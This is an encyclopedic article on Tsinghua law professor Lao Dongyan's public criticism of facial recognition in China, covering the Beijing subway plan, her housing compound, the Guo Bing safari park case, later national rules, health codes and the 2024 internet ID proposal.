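# Lao Dongyan as a public critic of facial recognition and surveillance in China

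## Lao Dongyan and the 2019 essay against face scans in Beijing's subway

Lao Dongyan (劳东燕, born 1974) is a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University in Beijing who writes for the general public against facial recognition and the spread of data collection by companies and the state. She received her doctorate from Peking University in 2004 and did research in Germany, the United States and Japan, according to *Lao Dongyan*, a profile by China Digital Times, a California-based site that follows Chinese censorship. She became known among lawyers for her work on criminal law in the "risk society", the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a society preoccupied with dangers of its own making. Criminal lawyers use the term when they ask how far a state may go in punishing dangerous conduct before anyone is harmed. The University of Toronto, in *Dongyan Lao*, counts four books and more than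 90 articles by her and calls her the most representative scholar in this field.

Lao Dongyan told an interviewer in 2020 that she became interested in facial recognition the year before, when the coffee machine at her school started offering discounts to people who paid with their faces. On 31 October 2019 she published an essay against a plan to scan faces at Beijing subway security checks, and it reached readers well beyond law schools. She was later involved in arguments over housing compounds, pandemic phone passes, a national internet ID and police records of drug use.

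Lao published the essay on her public account on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. Authors use public accounts to send articles to subscribers. Subscribers forward the articles to friends and group chats, whose members forward them again, so a professor with a modest following can reach a very large readership without going through an editor. Weibo, China's largest public microblogging platform, is more open because anyone can read a post, and users spread posts through reposts and hashtags. Legal commentary draws large audiences on Chinese social media. The criminal lawyer Luo Xiang, for example, has some 13 million followers on the video site Bilibili, according to David Ownby's introduction to Luo's *Luo Xiang on Purchasing Women and Children*.

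Chinese law holds online platforms responsible for what their users publish, so the companies filter for keywords and employ moderators, who delete posts on their own judgment or on instructions from officials. A platform can also mute an account, which leaves it visible but bars the author from posting for a set time. Readers often save copies of sensitive texts before they can be deleted, and some later accounts of Lao's writing rely on those copies.

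### Verification, identification and false matches

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numerical features and compares them with stored ones. The software can verify a claimed identity, as when a traveller presents an ID card and looks into a camera. It can also identify someone by searching a database for a matching face, even if the person has not claimed an identity.

An example shows why the difference matters in a subway. The fare gates on a metro line in the city of Jinan are said to err once in a million times (NFC World, *Jinan City metro installs face recognition at fare gates*). Suppose this is the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison. Under verification, a thief with a stolen card would get through about once in a million attempts. If a camera instead checked each passenger against a watch list of 10,000 faces,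 the chance of at least one false match for an innocent passenger would be 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 1%. Beijing's network carried 12.3 million passengers on an average workday in 2019, according to China Daily's *Beijing subway to use facial recognition technology* (2019), so there would be about 122,000 false alarms a day. If 100 people on the list traveled that day and the cameras caught them all, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be genuine.

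With a list of trusted passengers, false matches would let people through instead of stopping them. If a million people enrolled and the error rate were the same, a stranger would match somebody on the list about 63% of the time, so most of the city could use the fast lane. Engineers can require a closer match, which reduces false matches but turns away more enrolled passengers, or they can go back to verification by asking for a card or a phone first. The watch list, the trusted list and the assumption that errors are independent are invented for this example. Only the error rate and the passenger count come from reports, and the real Beijing system may have performed quite differently.

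### The plan

On 29 October 2019 Zhan Minghui, director of the Beijing Rail Traffic Control Center, told a transport forum that the subway would use facial recognition to classify passengers, so that guards could treat each group differently. Cameras would scan people entering stations. Those on a "white list" would get faster clearance, and those whose scan returned "abnormal feedback" would face extra checks, according to an AFP report in Hong Kong Free Press (2019). Zhan gave no timetable and did not explain what might trigger such feedback. Chinascope, citing a Taiwanese news agency, reported that the operator also planned to draw up "personnel classification criteria" and build a matching database of faces.

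Reports differed on what would decide a passenger's group. Asia Times, citing Beijing papers, reported that the system would sort people by criminal records, which the public security ministry would update, and that the camera maker Hikvision would help develop it. Xie Zhengguang, general manager of the Beijing Metro Operation company, spoke of a "passenger credit score". Sixth Tone's *Facial Recognition To Sort Beijing Subway Passengers for Screening* (2019) first identified this as the social credit system, a loose set of government schemes that rate people and firms for trustworthiness. The editors then corrected the story to say that the passenger score appeared to be separate. The subway already had its own points scheme, which since May had deducted credit from passengers who ate in the carriages.

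The officials had a real problem, because every passenger had to go through a security check and every bag through an X-ray machine. Cai reported in *China's subways track commuters as security takes on a silent, hi-tech face* that in 2018 the city employed nearly 30,000 guards at 882 subway checkpoints, at a cost of about 1.7 billion yuan (US$247 million) a year. One commuter told Cai that he lost at least ten minutes a day in the queue. Officials expected 17 million passengers a day by 2022, and a crush at a station entrance is itself dangerous. The argument was that the network would be quicker and safer if guards could let low-risk passengers through and focus on the rest.

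The guards cost less than half a yuan per ride, though, based on Chinascope's figure of 3.8 billion rides a year. The city stood to save mostly time, and cameras save little time if every bag still goes through the X-ray machine. The gain comes from letting some passengers skip the search. The scheme's safety therefore depended on whether a record of good behaviour predicts that a passenger is carrying nothing dangerous, and it is hard to see how not eating snacks on the train could predict that.

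### The argument of the essay

Lao's essay runs to about 2,900 words. Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, translated it for ChinAI, a newsletter of Chinese writing on artificial intelligence, and foreign writers mostly worked from his translation. The essay opens with exasperation, and her first reaction to the plan was "This is crazy", according to extracts in Asia Times' *China's academics tackle the Big Brother state* (2019). People already had to show an ID card to enter a campus or pick up their post, and to scan their face to check in at a hotel. She asked whether machines on every road would come next, so that the police could stop and search pedestrians at any time.

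Lao began her argument by claiming that the government controls any personal data that a company or other institution controls. Because particular people run the government, she wrote, a handful of individuals end up controlling everyone's facial data. This is both an empirical claim about how Chinese institutions work and a political one. A case from Guangzhou's subway gives it some support. When the subway opened a fast lane for passengers with good credit in 2018, the Ministry of Public Security authorised it to use passengers' information for the checks. Lao was worried about data flowing from companies to the state, and here it flowed the other way, but the case does show how easily the two could share data. It does not show that the state can access everything a company holds, which her wording implies.

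Lao next argued that the people in charge of the data are "obviously not God", in a translation quoted by CCAS, a New Delhi research centre on China. She wrote that they have selfish desires and weak points, so nobody can know how they will use the data. It may also leak or be stolen by hackers, and end up with criminals. Leaks in 2019 supported her concern. Earlier that year, the facial recognition company SenseNets had left the location data of 2.6 million people in Xinjiang in an unsecured database. Borak reports in *Nearly 80% of people in China worry about facial recognition data leaks* that a Chinese news outlet found 5,000 images of faces on sale online that December for less than two US dollars. People whose facial data is stolen can't replace their faces as they could a bank card number.

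Lao worried less about crime than about misuse by public authorities, which she wrote gave her "concern and fear" because she had no idea how it might harm her family, property, reputation, freedom or life. The passage, which Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor's social media denunciation of facial recognition* reproduces, is the most political in the essay and is more about power than software. Lao was asking where citizens can turn when the police, to whom they would normally report a fraud, hold the data.

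Two further complaints concern procedure. The China Project's *Backlash against facial recognition in Beijing* lists among her concerns the lack of public consultation, and the lack of openness about how the screening would work, along with the discrimination that might follow. Both are fundamentally legal points. Officials had announced the plan at an industry forum, whereas Beijing had held a public hearing before it raised subway fares in 2014. A public body that treats some citizens as suspects also ought to be able to name the law that allows it and the test it applies. That would have been difficult in 2019, because no specific Chinese law regulated facial recognition systems, as Mo (2019) noted in *Opposition to Facial Recognition Technology Grows*.

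Lao also wrote that in a normal society, individuals should be able to oppose any organisation's arbitrary access to their biometric data. This is close to the rule of informed consent, under which an organisation may collect data only if the person knows what it is collecting and why, and freely agrees. A commuter with no other way to get to work cannot freely agree to a scan at the station door. Defenders of the plan could answer that nobody consents to a bag search either, and that public safety has always allowed some checks without consent. That is partly fair, but a bag search leaves no permanent record, and a law usually sets the limits of such exceptions. Later national rules on facial recognition require "a specific purpose and sufficient necessity", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

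Lao also doubted that the scans would make the subway more efficient. This is the essay's most empirical claim and the easiest to test, because the operator could have timed the queues at one station with and without the cameras. The press accounts of the forum give passenger numbers but no such measurement.

Lao then turned from efficiency to security itself. Subway checks had begun with belongings, then extended to bodies, and were now to include faces. In a few years, she warned, they might require fingerprints or genes, and public transport might become a privilege for some members of society. She wrote that the "hysterical pursuit of security" had brought "complete suppression and panic". Her argument depends on why one step would lead to the next. Her reason seems to be that nobody had ever said how much security would be enough, so each measure became the starting point for another.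 This reasoning is close to her academic field, since a state that tries to remove all risk always has another reason to act. Lao offered no evidence that checks frighten people more than they reassure them, and many passengers would have disagreed with her.

Lao ends the essay with a request to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises the powers of China's legislature between its yearly sessions. In legal and quite respectful terms, she asked it to review the legitimacy of the subway's measure and to consider legislation against the arbitrary use of facial recognition. The committee's review procedure deals with regulations and similar documents, and a transport operator's plan may not have qualified, so her request for a law was probably more realistic than her request for a review.

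### What became of the plan

Beijing sorted subway passengers by face only in a small trial. According to Global Times' *Honest passengers first! Beijing subway trial of credit-based fast entry system* (2021), the trial began at Fuchengmen station in 2019, and no other station had one as of March 2021. Passengers with good credit records who had used the subway more than ten times could apply through a phone app, register their faces and wait for approval. Everyone else went through the ordinary check. By then, trials were expected at several more stations, according to a municipal report.

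The newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party's publishing group, quoted scholars on both sides. Xie Yongjiang, who studies internet law at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, defended the trial, saying it helped commuters and did not abuse data, but he thought large-scale use would be improper while the databases were incomplete. Zhu Tao, a professor at the Beijing University of Technology, doubted that the system could work across the whole network and worried about data sharing.

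Lao wrote on Weibo in January 2022 that the authorities had shelved the plan because of public opposition, but had then quietly introduced face recognition at five stations, with a full rollout expected soon. The post was online for less than 20 minutes, but CCAS summarised it. Her account fits the Global Times report if "the plan" means the compulsory sorting of all passengers. No official seems to have confirmed her view that public opposition was the cause. The pandemic could also explain at least the delay, because the scheme had required passengers to take off their masks before the check, which was out of the question from early 2020.

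The expected full rollout is harder to trace. More than a year after China dropped its zero-Covid policy, the subway still had a real-name boarding system, which its operator defended by citing existing safety rules, as Jiang reported in *China said goodbye to 'zero-Covid' rules over a year ago*. Real-name boarding ties a journey to a legal identity but does not by itself involve a face scan.

### Readers in China and the survey of late 2019

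China Digital Times calls the essay "widely-shared", but no public count of its readers in China has come to light. It appeared when many others were also discussing facial recognition. On 19 November, the state-run China Daily published a report by Cao and Askhar (2019), *Facial recognition triggers nationwide debate*, which opens with a 25-year-old passenger in Zhengzhou who felt uncomfortable because he did not know why the subway company was using his face.

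The best evidence of wider opinion is a survey by the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, a think tank attached to the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says* reports that the center asked 6,152 people in October and November 2019 about facial recognition at transport hubs, schools, residential complexes and shopping malls. About 80% worried that operators would leak their data through poor security, about 83% wanted a way to see or delete the data, and more than 73% wanted an alternative to facial recognition.

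A Financial Times article, which forum user aRNoLD reposted in *南都调查显示中国用户担忧面部识别被滥用*, reported that 57% of survey respondents worried that somebody was tracking their movements. Of those who had encountered facial recognition, about 60% had seen it fail to recognise them, and roughly a third had never signed a user agreement or privacy policy before using it.

The survey results support Lao's concerns about leaks and consent, but they give less support to her concerns about the state, since more respondents feared careless operators than tracking. Between 60% and 70% also thought that facial recognition made life safer and more convenient, and fewer than 44% wanted to restrict it. People who fill in an online questionnaire about privacy may also care more about privacy than other people do. The survey cannot measure the essay's effect because the fieldwork began in the same month.

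Other research suggests that public opinion was further from Lao's views. *Fear of nothing to hide?* combined a national survey with data on the locations of government cameras, and found that the cameras did not raise people's privacy concerns. Chinese citizens were in general very willing to accept them, though people may hesitate to criticise the government to a pollster. Still, a large part of the public probably shared Lao's irritation with shops, apps and housing managers, while far fewer shared her fear of the authorities.

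### The foreign picture of a lone critic

AFP's dispatch on the subway plan said that researchers had warned of privacy risks but that consumers had widely embraced the technology. Ding's translation gave foreign editors a contrasting view. The China Project used it to correct the "common misconception" that Chinese people do not care about data privacy. Boing Boing's writer was struck by how strongly Lao expected the Chinese state to respect the rule of law, which did not match what Western readers assume. Asia Times described academics as firing the "opening shots against Big Brother". When the site Reading the China Dream announced a second translation in March 2020, it recommended the essay both for what Lao says and "for the fact that she said it in China". China Digital Times called her "one of the lone voices" against the mass deployment of facial recognition.

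Several of these accounts draw on the same translation, so they are not independent evidence of how rare such criticism was, and it was not very rare. In early September, eight weeks before the essay, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned the head of the company behind Zao, an app that put users' faces into film clips, over its user agreement and the risk of leaks. Lu (2019), who taught law at Fudan University in Shanghai, responded to the affair in China Daily's *Facial recognition app a double-edged sword* by urging new legislation on facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition backlash grows in China* described warnings from Chinese media and high-ranking officials that month.

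Ordinary people objected too. Chen and Qu reported in *As facial recognition tech races ahead of regulation, Chinese residents grow nervous* that the software developer Wang Qiyu argued with a Shenzhen hotel for 20 minutes until it let him check in without a face scan. Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, had sued a wildlife park over its face scanners. By the end of November, an outcry over cameras that tracked pupils' behaviour in class had forced the education ministry to respond.

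Nearly all of these complaints targeted a business or a school, and the central government could take them up without embarrassment. It even led the criticism of Zao. Lao criticized a security measure of Beijing's transport authorities and wrote that she feared officials more than thieves. Few people in China were publishing such statements under their own names in 2019, and in this narrower sense the foreign label is partly true.

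## Face scans at a housing compound and a wildlife park, 2020 to 2022

In March 2020, just over four months after the subway essay, Lao learned from posters in the lifts of her Beijing housing compound that every resident was being asked to download an app and submit face data for a new entry system. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, published the fullest English account of what followed, a summary of a magazine profile of her.

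Lao looked into the technology and posted her objections in a WeChat group of more than 200 residents. A worried neighbour then invited her into another group of nearly 500, where she got a stronger response. Until then the residents had mostly complained about having to show their property certificates. Many now shared her concern about the scans, although many had already handed over their face data. China Digital Times says she led a group of homeowners, which makes the protest sound more organised than in TechNode's account.

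On 15 March she wrote a legal opinion arguing that the plan broke existing law. She sent it to the property management company and to the neighbourhood committee, a residents' body that carries out tasks for the local government. A few days later the director of the street office, the lowest tier of city administration, phoned to invite her to a meeting with both. Lao told them that notifying residents was not the same as getting their consent, and that criminal law treats taking personal data without consent as illegal acquisition. The officials seemed to care mostly about their legal risk and asked her how to avoid it.

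Lao asked who would keep the data. The officials suggested the management company's local network, a government service centre or the police, but had not decided, although residents were already submitting face scans. Shen's *Facial recognition data leaks are rampant in China* reports that, according to Lao, the head of the neighbourhood committee told her the local police had demanded the system. This account is second-hand, but it supports the subway essay's claim about data passing from companies to the state better than the Guangzhou fast lane does.

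At the end of the meeting, the street office said residents who did not want to submit face scans could instead use a key card, register with an ID card or open the gate with a phone app. Lao had won residents a choice, but the scanners were still installed.

Managers elsewhere had practical reasons for wanting face scanners. Workers' Daily (2020) reported from a compound in Beijing's Changping district where a notice had given residents four days to register for face entry. A manager said guards had worked day and night during the epidemic to keep outsiders out, and the scanners were meant to reduce their workload. Some residents liked the convenience and expected the compound to be safer, while others feared data leaks. Key cards also keep strangers out, but residents can lend them to other people.

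### The Renwu profile and Lao's list of misconceptions

On 15 December 2020 Renwu, a Chinese magazine that specialises in profiles, published the story of the compound under a title that TechNode translates as "Trapped by face recognition". Renwu had caused an outcry in September with an exposé of the algorithms that push delivery drivers to drive dangerously. Lao had described her dispute at a university seminar the same month, and Shen had reported it in English, but the profile brought it to general readers across China.

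The public was already concerned about facial recognition when the profile of Lao appeared. In mid-November a video had gone viral of a man wearing a motorcycle helmet to a property sales office in Jinan, supposedly to hide his face from the cameras, though it turned out to be staged. Later that month the authorities in Nanjing ordered sales offices to remove facial recognition, and the Party journal Banyuetan called for legal limits. Two weeks after the profile, Global Times' *Facial recognition systems boycotted at some Chinese cities' residential communities* (2020) reported that residents in Beijing and Shanghai were refusing the scans. Some of them may have read about Lao, but the complaints in Changping predated the profile. The profile probably did more to build her reputation as a critic than to increase opposition to the scans.

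In the profile, Lao argued that data problems arise where security is weakest. She saw nothing that would motivate a property manager to protect thousands of people's face data properly.

Adrian (2026) reposted a longer statement of Lao's views in English, *Five Common Misconceptions About Facial Recognition*. It describes leaks and a face-swapping app from 2019 as events of "this year", so Lao probably wrote the original late in 2019. The main misconception, in her view, is that facial recognition only checks who somebody is. With enough cameras, it can also trace a person's daily movements, match people to vehicles and identify their relatives and frequent contacts. She called it naive to say that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear, because wrongful convictions and corruption happen. She also cited a security contest at which a young graduate got past a face-scanning door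 lock in two and a half minutes and replaced the faces stored on it.

Lao then answered some common objections. Some people asked why faces should be treated differently from fingerprints. She replied that the authorities have a statutory basis for taking fingerprints for identity documents, and that people notice when they give a fingerprint. A camera can capture a face from a distance, hundreds of times a day. Others pointed to airports, and she replied that a passenger who accepts a scan before a flight has not agreed to any other use of the data.

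She also rejected letting subway passengers choose whether to be scanned. She thought that most would refuse if properly informed, and that separate channels would cost too much in crowded stations. Her guess that most would refuse is the weakest part of the text, because most respondents to the late 2019 survey thought the technology made life safer and more convenient. A few months later, her own compound adopted a voluntary scheme. Cost was less of an obstacle there because a gate needs only a card reader beside the camera.

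The text ends with demands on companies and public authorities. Companies should explain the risks and get consent before collecting facial data, collect no more than the purpose requires, keep it safe, delete it on request and not reuse it for other purposes. They should not share it with anyone else, including government agencies, without consent, except in narrow cases involving criminal investigations or national security. Public authorities should not collect ordinary citizens' facial data without clear legal authorisation.

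### Guo Bing against Hangzhou Safari Park

Guo Bing, the Hangzhou law lecturer, had filed his suit on 28 October 2019, three days before Lao published the subway essay. Lao recounts the case, which the Chinese press called the "first facial recognition case", in *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* (2022), an article in Global Law Review. In April 2019 Guo had bought an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park for himself and his wife, for 1,360 yuan. The park took their names, ID numbers, photographs and fingerprints. In July it texted pass holders about activating facial recognition. In October it shut down the fingerprint gates and told pass holders they could not enter without registering their faces.

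Guo asked for a refund, and the park refused. He told a newspaper that he was suing to fight the abuse of facial recognition, not to get compensation, according to Shen in *China's first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling*.

On 20 November 2020 a district court awarded Guo 1,038 yuan, with 678 yuan for his loss under the contract and 360 yuan for travel. It ordered the park to delete his facial data, including the photograph, but refused to declare the park's notices invalid. Both sides appealed. On 9 April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the award and ordered the park to delete his fingerprints as well. The provincial high court later rejected his request for a retrial.

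China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021) explains the courts' reasoning. The district court held that Chinese law lets businesses collect personal data if the collection is lawful, justified and necessary and the customer consents. It accepted faster entry for visitors as a sufficient purpose. It found that Guo had agreed to fingerprinting because he knew about it before he paid, but that he had not known about face scans or been told that the park might use his photograph for one. The appeal judges added that the park had no reason to keep his fingerprints once it had stopped using them.

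The courts decided what the park owed Guo, but not whether it could require face scans from new customers. A commentator in Xinmin Evening News (2020) pointed this out three days after the first ruling. Nothing in the appeal ruling stopped the park from turning away a new customer who refused a scan, so state media overstated the result when, as Shen reported, they told people they could now "bravely say no to facial recognition".

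### Lao's criticism of the judgments

Lao welcomed the deletion orders, but she thought the judges had read the law selectively in industry's favour. Most of her objections stemmed from their decision to treat the case as a contract dispute between equals. Guo had relied on consumer and cybersecurity laws, which place duties on the stronger party. Lao argued that if people have a right to their biometric data, the park had violated that right as well as broken a contract.

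Lao then disputed the judges' view that Guo had consented, which they inferred from his giving his fingerprints and using them at the gate. She replied that consent is valid only if the person knows the risks, and the park's notices had mentioned none. The judges also thought Guo had a choice, because he could have bought single tickets. At 220 yuan each, a couple would have spent more on single tickets than on the pass by their fourth visit. Lao wrote that a real choice would have been another way for pass holders to prove who they were.

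The article's best argument is that staff could have used an ID card to check that the person at the gate had bought the pass, so there was no need for visitors to give up biometric data in return for the discount. This also counts against the finding that the scans were necessary. Lao thought slightly faster entry was far too small a benefit to justify the risk of a leak.

She also objected that the judges had left it to Guo to prove that the park mishandled his data, when a customer can't see how the park handles it. They had also ordered the park to delete the data but refused Guo's request to have a third party watch, so he had to trust the park to do it.

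Guo had spent almost 18 months in two courts to win 1,038 yuan. Lao concluded that a rational customer would put up with the scans and a clever company would keep collecting face data. Hardly anyone sues, and a company that loses only has to delete the data and pay a little compensation. In her academic work on criminal law, she similarly asks judges to consider how people will behave after a ruling. But she had no figures on how businesses reacted to the ruling in Guo's case, and some may fear bad publicity more than damages.

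Much can be said in the judges' defense. Lao acknowledged that the detailed national standard on consent she cited was only a recommendation, although she read it as spelling out the binding Cybersecurity Law. A ruling that the notices were void would also have affected pass holders who were not in court. The park had a reasonable business case too, since people are tempted to lend annual passes, a scanner catches this quickly, and many visitors would rather look into a camera than find an ID card. If courts banned every system that had a slower alternative, businesses could automate very little that involves personal data.

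Lao responded that judges should develop the law in hard cases, and that a draft privacy law published in October 2020 had offered guidance. But following a draft is a lot to expect of a district court. China Justice Observer viewed the judgments more favorably than she did because the judges had examined necessity as well as consent. The order to delete fingerprints Guo had willingly provided supports that reading.

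The article ends by arguing that technology is not neutral. Lao says developers build their own aims and interests into a technology from the start, while the people whose faces end up in the database have no say. In this case, she argues, companies gain profits and the government gains control. Defenders of facial recognition often compare it to a kitchen knife, which does good or harm depending on who holds it, but Lao calls this a false premise. She would have the law forbid facial recognition in principle and allow it by exception. That is stricter than her view of self-driving cars, which she would permit under ordinary rules, but milder than the ban on implanting gene-edited embryos.

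Events at Lao's own compound roughly illustrate her point. The notice asked every resident for a face scan, and officials offered alternatives only after she complained. A defender of the knife comparison could still point out that the scanners became much less objectionable once residents could use a card instead.

### What the law required from 2021

By the time the article came out in early 2022, new national rules had already made parts of the judgments out of date. In July 2021, the Supreme People's Court published rules for civil cases about facial recognition, which took effect on 1 August. The court's vice president, Yang Wanming, acknowledged that the public was "increasingly worried", according to IAPP (2021), an association of privacy professionals. The Personal Information Protection Law, China's general privacy statute, took effect in November.

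Under the court's rules, if a property manager makes facial recognition the only way in and a resident asks for another reasonable method, judges must support the resident (China Justice Observer, *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of Law*, 2021). This fits the situation at Lao's compound almost exactly. Consent is also invalid if a business bundles it with other permissions or requires it for a service that doesn't need the face data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme People's Court of China publishes Judicial Interpretation regarding facial recognition*.

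Jia and Zhang (2024), two Shanghai legal scholars writing in the Russian journal Pravovedenie, describe further changes. A company that claims it handled facial data lawfully must prove the facts behind that claim, and people who sue can recover reasonable lawyers' fees. These rules address much of what Lao disliked about Guo's case, but they have exceptions, such as for public health emergencies.

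A tenant in Tianjin, Gu Cheng, soon tested them. He had agreed to a face scan when he moved in, then repeatedly objected that there was no other way to enter. A district court dismissed his suit because he could not show that his data had leaked and because it accepted the scans as an epidemic measure. In May 2022 the Tianjin No. 1 Intermediate People's Court (2022) reversed the decision, finding no evidence that epidemic rules had required the scans. It ordered the management company to delete his data and give him another way in within five days, and to pay his legal fees of 6,200 yuan.

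Gu fared far better than Guo because the company paid his lawyer's fees in full, though the sum was small for the company. Gu had also asked for written proof of the deletion, but the judges did not order it, so Lao's complaint that deletion could not be verified still applied. The judges objected only to the lack of an alternative to the scanners, which they praised for making a crowded compound safer and quicker to enter.

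Some managers ignored the rule. Xinmin Evening News (2023) reported in February on a Shanghai compound of 2,882 households whose managers had just converted the lifts to face scans and stopped accepting cards. A man who lived above the tenth floor came home from work, could not start the lift and called the police. The officers fetched a guard, who started it by scanning his own face. Police at the scene said there had been many such calls that evening.

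The Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent for sensitive data such as faces and lets people have their data deleted when they withdraw consent, both of which Lao had asked for. The law does much less to meet her demands about the state. Cameras that identify people in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs, but separate consent is not required if the images are used only for that purpose. Lao had wanted public authorities to have clear legal authorisation before collecting faces. The law provides one, but it is surely much broader than she had in mind.

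In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the police ministry issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*, in force since 1 June 2025. The measures extend the rule on alternatives beyond housing, so a face scan cannot be the only way to prove one's identity anywhere another method would work equally well. Face data should normally stay on the device that collected it, which makes it harder to pass on to others.

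The law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *China* (2025) shows how the regulators softened their 2023 draft. The draft would have required businesses to prefer other methods where these worked as well, and to register once they held 10,000 people's face data. The final text drops the preference and raises the threshold to 100,000. The lawyers think a scan counts as necessary if it has practical value, such as more convenience for customers. If they are right, the test is close to the one Lao criticised in Guo's case. According to *Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the measures do not cover research or the training of algorithms, and they apply mainly to the private sector.

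### How much of this was Lao's doing

Lao influenced the outcome at her own compound. She sent a legal opinion, officials called her in within days, and residents got three ways through the gate besides face scans.

There is much less evidence that Lao influenced the national rules. In 2019 she asked the legislature's standing committee for a law against the arbitrary use of facial recognition, and less than two years later China had a privacy law that covered faces. But the legislature was already drafting a privacy law in 2020, as CSIS's *Coming into Focus* (2020) noted. CSIS described the process as largely top-down and thought that civil society had few means of shaping it. Hangzhou had also proposed a ban on compulsory biometric entry to shared facilities in October 2020, two months before Renwu published its profile. Lao's article on the judgments came out after the 2021 rules, so it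 can't have influenced them.

Guo's connection to the privacy law is better documented. According to China Justice Observer, he submitted a proposal on biometric data during the public consultation on the draft, although there is no sign of what the drafters did with it. Baker McKenzie links the 2025 rule on alternatives to earlier court cases and the Supreme People's Court's rules. Other legal scholars, including Lao's Tsinghua colleague Cheng Xiao, made similar arguments about consent. People's Daily (2025) quoted Cheng when the measures came out.

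No known official account of the rules credits Lao. She may still have influenced them indirectly, since the court cited public worry and she had done a lot to express that worry. But the outcry over Guo's case, the press campaigns and the leaks all came in the same two years, and nobody has found a way to separate her effect from theirs.

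## Health codes, displayed real names and the national internet ID, 2022 to 2024

Early in 2022, around the time her article on Guo Bing's case came out, Lao was also posting on Weibo, in a much angrier tone, about how officials enforced the zero-Covid policy. In the short-lived post of 29 January, which also complained about face scans returning to the subway, she described people hurt by the epidemic rules. A woman eight months pregnant sat outside a hospital in the snow, about to miscarry. An old man having a heart attack lost his chance of treatment because he had to wait for a Covid test. Staff at a quarantine checkpoint would not let a mother go home, although she had passed 18 rounds of testing, and she walked the streets with her daughter until dawn.

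"Everything is done in the name of security or social stability," Lao wrote, in CCAS's translation. She had made the same complaint about the pursuit of security in her subway essay, but this time there were victims. She also blamed people like herself for putting up with such things and so letting others go on doing wrong, and she called for "a firm counterattack".

In May Lao criticised Beijing's decision to connect its public transport ticketing to the health code, the colour-coded phone pass that people in China needed to enter any public place during the pandemic. She argued that the connection let the authorities see at once who people were, where they had been and whom they knew, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance*. She also thought that officials could use the code to restrict movement indefinitely, and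 that the data was now more likely to leak. Officials had promised to use it only for disease control, but Lao replied that without a law, people harmed by a leak would have nowhere to seek redress.

On 23 May, Lao wrote, "I'm human, not a zoo animal." Censors deleted the post the same day. Two days later she posted twice more and tagged the Supreme People's Court and the national prosecutors' office. The link could help health officials find strangers who had shared a carriage with an infected person, which is otherwise difficult. But that would only justify keeping travel records for a few weeks, and a law could have set such a limit.

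In June 2022, people trying to recover their savings from banks in Henan province found that their health codes had turned from green to red, as Koetse reported in *The Curious Case of the Henan Bank Depositors*. This supports Lao's fear that officials would use the codes for purposes other than controlling Covid. Her fear that the codes would restrict movement indefinitely did not come true, because China dropped its zero-Covid policy at the end of the year.

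That September, a month before a Communist Party congress, the posts on Lao's Weibo account disappeared. She had more than 400,000 followers by then, according to Chen in *Another China policy critic vanishes from social media ahead of party congress*. Lao declined to comment, and the cause is unknown. Other policy critics had recently gone quiet by choice or lost their posts to censors, so either Lao or censors could have removed hers.

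In October 2023 Weibo told users with more than a million followers that it would display their real names, and it planned to extend the rule to those with half a million. Lao warned that people with distinctive names who were abused online could also be harassed offline, and that swindlers could use the details to choose victims, according to Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo*. Hu Xijin, a Global Times commentator, supported the rule because he thought the public should know who was addressing it. Nationalist bloggers were split, and one with over two million followers feared that angry readers would complain to the blogger's employer.

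### How the internet ID works

On 26 July 2024 the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for a national internet ID, a state-issued number and certificate that users can use to prove their identity to websites and apps. The public had until 25 August to comment. The ministry had put a pilot version of the ID app in Apple's App Store in June 2023.

The ID is another way to meet an old requirement. Real-name registration, a national rule since 2012, requires users to prove their legal identity to use online services. Most platforms comply by asking for a mobile phone number. Hu Ling, who studies internet law at Peking University, explained in Nanfengchuang's *“网号网证”要来了,会怎样* (2024) that this is enough because people must show identification to get a number, so the platform can rely on the phone company's check. Some platforms ask for more than a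 phone number. Huawei's cloud software asks for a face scan, according to China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media.

To get an internet ID, a user downloads the police ministry's app and submits a name, an identity document number, a phone number and a face scan. Gong and Qu, two data-protection lawyers, found this by trying the app for *A Deep Dive into China's Network ID Proposal*. The service uses the face scan to check that the applicant is the person on the document, and compares the details with the national population database. It then issues a "network number", a string of letters and digits that belongs to one person but does not reveal a name, and a "network certificate" that carries the number. Gong and Qu liken the pair to an ID number and an ID card.

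When the user later registers with a participating app, the app checks with the state service whether the user is a real, verified person. The service normally returns only the result, without the user's name or phone number. According to Gong and Qu, the app does not receive the network number either, so it cannot use that number to build a profile. If the user agrees, the service can give further details to businesses, such as banks, that are legally required to know more about their customers.

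With the internet ID, a platform learns less about a user than it does under ordinary registration, but the state could learn more. The police can already trace an account through its phone number, but platforms and phone companies hold those records. The ministry's own service answers each internet ID request, so the ministry could know which platforms a person has registered with and when, without seeing what the person reads or writes there. People can also avoid ordinary registration by borrowing somebody else's account or phone number, and critics quoted in USAGM's *China's proposal to create a cyber ID system faces criticism* (2024) feared that a single ID would prevent this.

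### Lao's argument of July 2024

Lao responded on Weibo on 30 July. Her post was soon gone, but the foreign press had translated parts of it.

Lao called the claim of protecting personal information "a facade", in a translation quoted by PYMNTS's *China's Data Watchdog Proposes Digital ID Rollout Amid Expert Backlash*. She pointed out that China's internet users had already had to give their details to hundreds of sites and apps, so there was little hope of protecting that information now. This is a weak reason to reject the ID, because people open new accounts all the time, and Gong and Qu think platforms would have to delete the old phone numbers of users who switched. The state's own leaks are more damaging to the official case. China Media Project cites the hacking of a Shanghai police database in 2022, as well as the theft of more than 500 million people's details through Weibo in 2020.

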